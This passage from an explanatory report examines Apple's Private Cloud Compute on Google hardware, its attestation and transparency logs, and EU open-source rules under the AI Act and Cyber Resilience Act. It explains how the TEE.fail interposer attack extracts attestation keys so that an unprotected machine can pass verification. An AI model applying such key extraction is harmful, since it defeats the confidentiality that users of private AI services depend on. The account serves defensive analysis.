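Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding requests would go to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. Apple's older servers remain in use. Apple also built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini. In *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, Stan (2026) put the model behind the new Siri at 1.2 trillion parameters.

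According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's executives said Siri does not share the model infrastructure that serves Google's own customers. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and says it will publish all the compiled code for the Google servers too. But it introduced the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest users had fewer of them.

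These servers need two kinds of attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, on this type of hardware, Intel's TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it, and signs a measurement of the software inside. The GPU provides its own signed report and releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the whole chain of evidence passes verification.

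PCC has also become more complicated. In July, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded new topics in the contents of Apple's security guide. They include an agent that holds longer conversations and keeps limited data between requests, and "transitive trust", in which one server checks other servers on behalf of the user's device. Researchers now have more software to inspect, and "stateless", Apple's word for servers that keep nothing, needs a more careful definition than it did in 2024.

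### Who controls the hardware keys

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. On PCC's original servers, Apple designs the chip, certifies its keys, approves the software and runs the log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design far better than many others, but warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple certified a key that somebody could copy out of the chip, an iPhone could not detect this. Mortensen, whose company sells a competing service, also lists Apple's control of key generation and the supply chain among the things users must take on trust.

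The Google servers depend less on a single hardware maker. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors. But users now have to trust the chips and firmware of several companies, and researchers had already broken some of the technology involved.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs). TEEs are the protected areas that technologies such as TDX create. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

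The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. The same data written to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value, as long as the encryption key stays the same. As a much simplified example, suppose a program writes the bits of a secret key, one at a time, to the same address. An attacker who records the encrypted values A, B, B, A cannot decrypt them, but knows that the bits are either 0110 or 1001. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies the same weakness behind Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, and adds that fixing it requires changing the processor's encryption hardware.

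The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that an unprotected computer is running approved software inside a TEE. They also used stolen keys to run AI programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks and that it planned no countermeasures. SC Media reported that Intel had none planned either. This limit is reasonable for a product that protects against remote hackers, but it is less reassuring for users who want protection from the company that owns the data center.

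*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the device by hand. Apple planned for physical attacks from the start, and it keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google hardware that belongs to PCC. If the checks work as intended, a key stolen from a server bought elsewhere should not be accepted. An attacker would have to reach a machine on the list and defeat the second vendor's evidence.

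Apple also tries to limit the damage from a compromised server by encrypting each request for only a few servers, which the system selects without knowing who the user is. If there were 1,000 servers and 10 of them could read each request, one compromised server could read at most 1% of requests, even if the attacker intercepted all the traffic. The attacker would still have up to a 63% chance of being able to read at least one request from a user who sent 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This makes it hard to single out a particular person, but gives frequent users less protection from random exposure.

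Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The Google servers in PCC use Intel processors, so this attack does not apply to them.

### Who watches the log

A transparency log deters secret changes only if somebody looks at it. Each device automatically checks that a server's software is in the log, but not whether a new entry is suspicious. If Apple logged a release that recorded users' requests, every iPhone would accept it until a person examined the image and reported it.

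The operator of a log could also show different versions of it to different people. Observers have to save and compare the roots they receive to detect this. Apple's research tools let anyone list the releases and check the log's consistency, and users can export a record of their own device's PCC requests. These tools make outside monitoring possible, but no one is required to do it.

### Google's and Meta's versions

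Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to provide AI features for WhatsApp messages. Mortensen considers its approach essentially the same as Apple's. Unlike Apple, Meta uses a log run by another company, so Meta could not rewrite the record alone. Before the launch, Meta hired outside auditors, including Trail of Bits. They found that a server read a settings file after the hardware had measured the server's software. A malicious operator could have used that file to load extra code without changing the attestation. Meta fixed the flaw.

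Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on its Pixel phones. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system and found, among other problems, that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' addresses might reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many users' traffic passes through the relay at once. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the ways user data could be exposed, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it.

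## European rules that rely on openness

Apple, Google and Meta chose to let outsiders inspect their private AI services, but in the European Union openness also has legal consequences. The AI Act exempts developers of some open models from documentation duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, exempts unpaid volunteers and makes companies responsible for the open-source code in the products they sell.

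### The AI Act's exemption for open models

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, have had duties under the AI Act. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

| Duty | Article | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
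| Inform companies that build the model into their own systems | 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | 54 | No | Yes |

The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* gives the conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption was still in the online text in June 2026.

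The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these conditions strictly. A provider loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, or if its licence allows only research, forbids commercial use or excludes companies with very many users. On this reading, Llama does not qualify. The guidelines are not binding, but the EU's AI Office uses them to enforce the Act, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

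The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training OLMo 2's largest model took about a ninth of that, by the estimate given earlier.

inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises the Act's definition of open source as minimalist, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use. The guidelines largely deal with the second complaint, but the first still stands. (The Open Source AI Definition asks for more, including the training code.)

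A closed model's technical documentation has to describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. An exempt open-source provider only has to publish a summary of the training content. The exemption saves small developers paperwork and may encourage them to publish their models, but the weights are a poor substitute for the missing documents because people can't read them.

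Article 2 has a separate exemption for complete AI systems released under open-source licences. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems.

### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, and it applies in full from 11 December 2027. A person's duties depend on how they supply the software:

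- **Manufacturers** supply it commercially. They must assess its risks, provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and attach the CE marking, the EU's label for products that meet its rules.
- **Open-source software stewards** are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Article 24 requires them to have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and serious incidents.
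- **Individuals who publish free software without monetising it** have no duties, and nor do people who contribute code to somebody else's project.

Stewards do not face administrative fines, as the European Commission explains on its page about open source. Manufacturers that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby, would have had no duties under this law. An organisation like the one behind OpenSSL would probably count as a steward.

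The Commission approved guidance on these categories in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a project does not become commercial by offering optional paid support or by including a donation link, even if the donations exceed its costs. A company that has paid and free versions of the same program is a manufacturer for the paid version and has a steward's duties for the free one.

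### What due diligence includes

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that components from other people do not compromise their product's security. This includes open-source components that nobody sells. Recital 34, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, suggests one or more of four actions, depending on the risk:

1. Check whether the component has the CE marking.
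2. Check whether it receives regular security updates.
3. Look for known flaws in public vulnerability databases.
4. Carry out additional security tests.

In mid-March 2024, XZ Utils 5.6.0 would have passed most of the checks on this list. It had no CE marking, but an unpaid project wouldn't need one. Jia Tan had been publishing regular releases, and no database listed the backdoor until Freund disclosed it. Only the fourth action, testing, might have revealed the backdoor, if the tests had measured how long SSH logins took.

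The Cyber Resilience Act does not mention comparing a release artifact with its source repository or rebuilding it, so nobody has to do either. A manufacturer could do so as an additional test, and an authority might expect it for a very risky component. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) suggested that manufacturers rely on the supplier's specifications and security documents, plus functional tests where appropriate. LiteLLM 1.107.0 might well have passed a functional test, because the malware was added to a working program.

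The guidance also treats the automated pipelines that build software as internal systems, outside the legal definition of the product. Manufacturers must still consider risks that arise during production, but the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM took place in the pipelines of open-source suppliers, which companies using their packages do not control.

Article 13(6) is more demanding. It requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in its own product, and share any fix it has written. Companies using inference servers such as SGLang had no duty to pass on what they found.

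### An example: one product with two free components

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a program for searching contracts, which customers install on their own computers. The program contains a Python library from PyPI, written by an unpaid volunteer, that splits long documents. It also contains an unmodified open-weight model that qualifies for the AI Act's exemption.

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
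| The volunteer | None |
| PyPI | None as a seller or distributor, because hosting a package is not enough (recital 20) |
| The model's developer | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| The company | All the duties of a manufacturer, for the whole product |

The company first assesses the risks. Customers will open contracts from strangers, so a malformed document could exploit a flaw in the library. The company therefore looks up the library's update history and known flaws, and tests it with damaged files. The company has to produce this evidence itself because the volunteer doesn't have to supply documents or answer emails.

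It is unclear whether due diligence for components directly covers the model's weights. The regulation defines software as computer code, which the draft guidance explains as source code or machine code, and weights are neither. But the company's risk assessment covers the whole product, so the company should at least check the model's file format and read any loading code. It cannot demand the information that Article 53(1)(b) would have entitled it to if the model were closed.

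If the company trains the model further, it could become a model provider itself. CADE puts the threshold at more than a third of the computing used for the original training. By the earlier estimate, OLMo 2's largest model would cost about $1.6 million to train, so the company would have to spend over $530,000 on additional training to cross the threshold, far more than ordinary adaptation costs.

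According to Orrick, the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover software that customers only use remotely, such as through a website, although it can cover the servers behind an installed app. Many companies run inference servers only to provide online services, so they would often have no duty under the Act to check the servers' code or report flaws in it. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, sets security rules for larger cloud providers.

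### Software bills of materials

The company must also draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in its product. Annex I requires this list to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the packages that the product uses directly.

An SBOM is most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1.107.0, a manufacturer could have searched its SBOMs for that version and found the affected products within minutes. Before the discovery, the entry would have looked normal, because an SBOM usually identifies a component without showing whether it is safe.

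The minimum list can also omit code that a product uses. The backdoored library in XZ reached SSH as a transitive dependency, so an SBOM limited to top-level packages could have left it out. Code that developers copy into their own files, as SGLang's developers did from vLLM, may not appear either.

Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs, but authorities can request them to assess how much the EU depends on particular components. Authorities must keep the individual lists confidential. Such an assessment could show which volunteer projects many products depend on, and therefore where paid review would be most useful.

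### Reporting within 24 hours

Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products that were on the market before then.

Suppose that a manufacturer had included LiteLLM 1.107.0 in a product and learned of the malware when PyPI quarantined it, at 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Malicious code in a product counts as a severe incident, so the deadlines would have been:

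| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 22 October, 13:23 |
| Fuller notification | 24 October, 13:23 |
| Final report | One month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected customers. These deadlines start when it becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never examines its components has nothing to report until somebody else finds the problem. ENISA's reporting platform opened on the day the duty began, but it had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Companies have to keep their own evidence of when they became aware.

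Article 24, which extends reporting duties to stewards, is not among the provisions that apply early. On a literal reading, stewards therefore have no duty to report until December 2027.

### Missing standards

The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements are broad, and manufacturers want to know exactly what satisfies them. Once the EU has listed a technical standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The EU had not listed any standards for the Act by 27 July 2026.

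About 41 standards are planned under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives deadlines of 31 October 2026 for the two central standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, and 31 December 2026 for those on particular products. The rest are due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the law applies in full. These standards could still recommend comparing artifacts with their source, which would give manufacturers a practical reason to make the comparison.

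The July guidance is not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### Objections from foundations and manufacturers

When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, open-source organisations feared it would be much worse for them. GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works for developers* (2023) warned that package managers might count as distributors, which would have given services like PyPI legal duties for the packages they host. Recital 20 now largely removes that risk. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* describes a fear that developers would stop releasing code to avoid liability. Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, which develops open-source internet software, credits independent members of the community with helping to fix such problems during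 the negotiations (in *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*).

The role of steward is still contentious. Heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reported that the Eclipse Foundation started a working group on the law, with members including Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch, and that its first white paper dealt with open questions about stewards. An industry coalition welcomed the July guidance but complained that it does not exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* lists this as an unresolved concern, along with possible overlap between the Act and the NIS 2 Directive.

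The complaint about stewards has some merit, but the risk seems small. A company that lends a project one engineer might withdraw that engineer if it feared new duties. However, a company counts as a steward only if it gives sustained support that keeps the project viable, and stewards face no fines.

A more basic problem is that many manufacturers may each have to check the same volunteer's library. Article 25 could reduce this duplication by allowing the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes, which would assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the law's requirements. Manufacturers, users or public bodies could pay for an attestation, so the volunteer would not have to. Like shared cargo-vet audits, attestations would save work but might leave many companies relying on a single reviewer.

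### Supplier attestations in the United States

US federal policy has become less prescriptive. From 2022 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies to have software suppliers sign statements that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 its memorandum M-26-05 withdrew that general requirement. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs and may still ask for the signed statement or an SBOM.

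These rules cover what the government buys, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act covers products sold to anyone in the EU. But the American form went further than recital 34 in linking source to artifact. Suppliers had to state that they kept records, as far as feasible, of where their own code and third-party components came from, though they did not have to rebuild those components.
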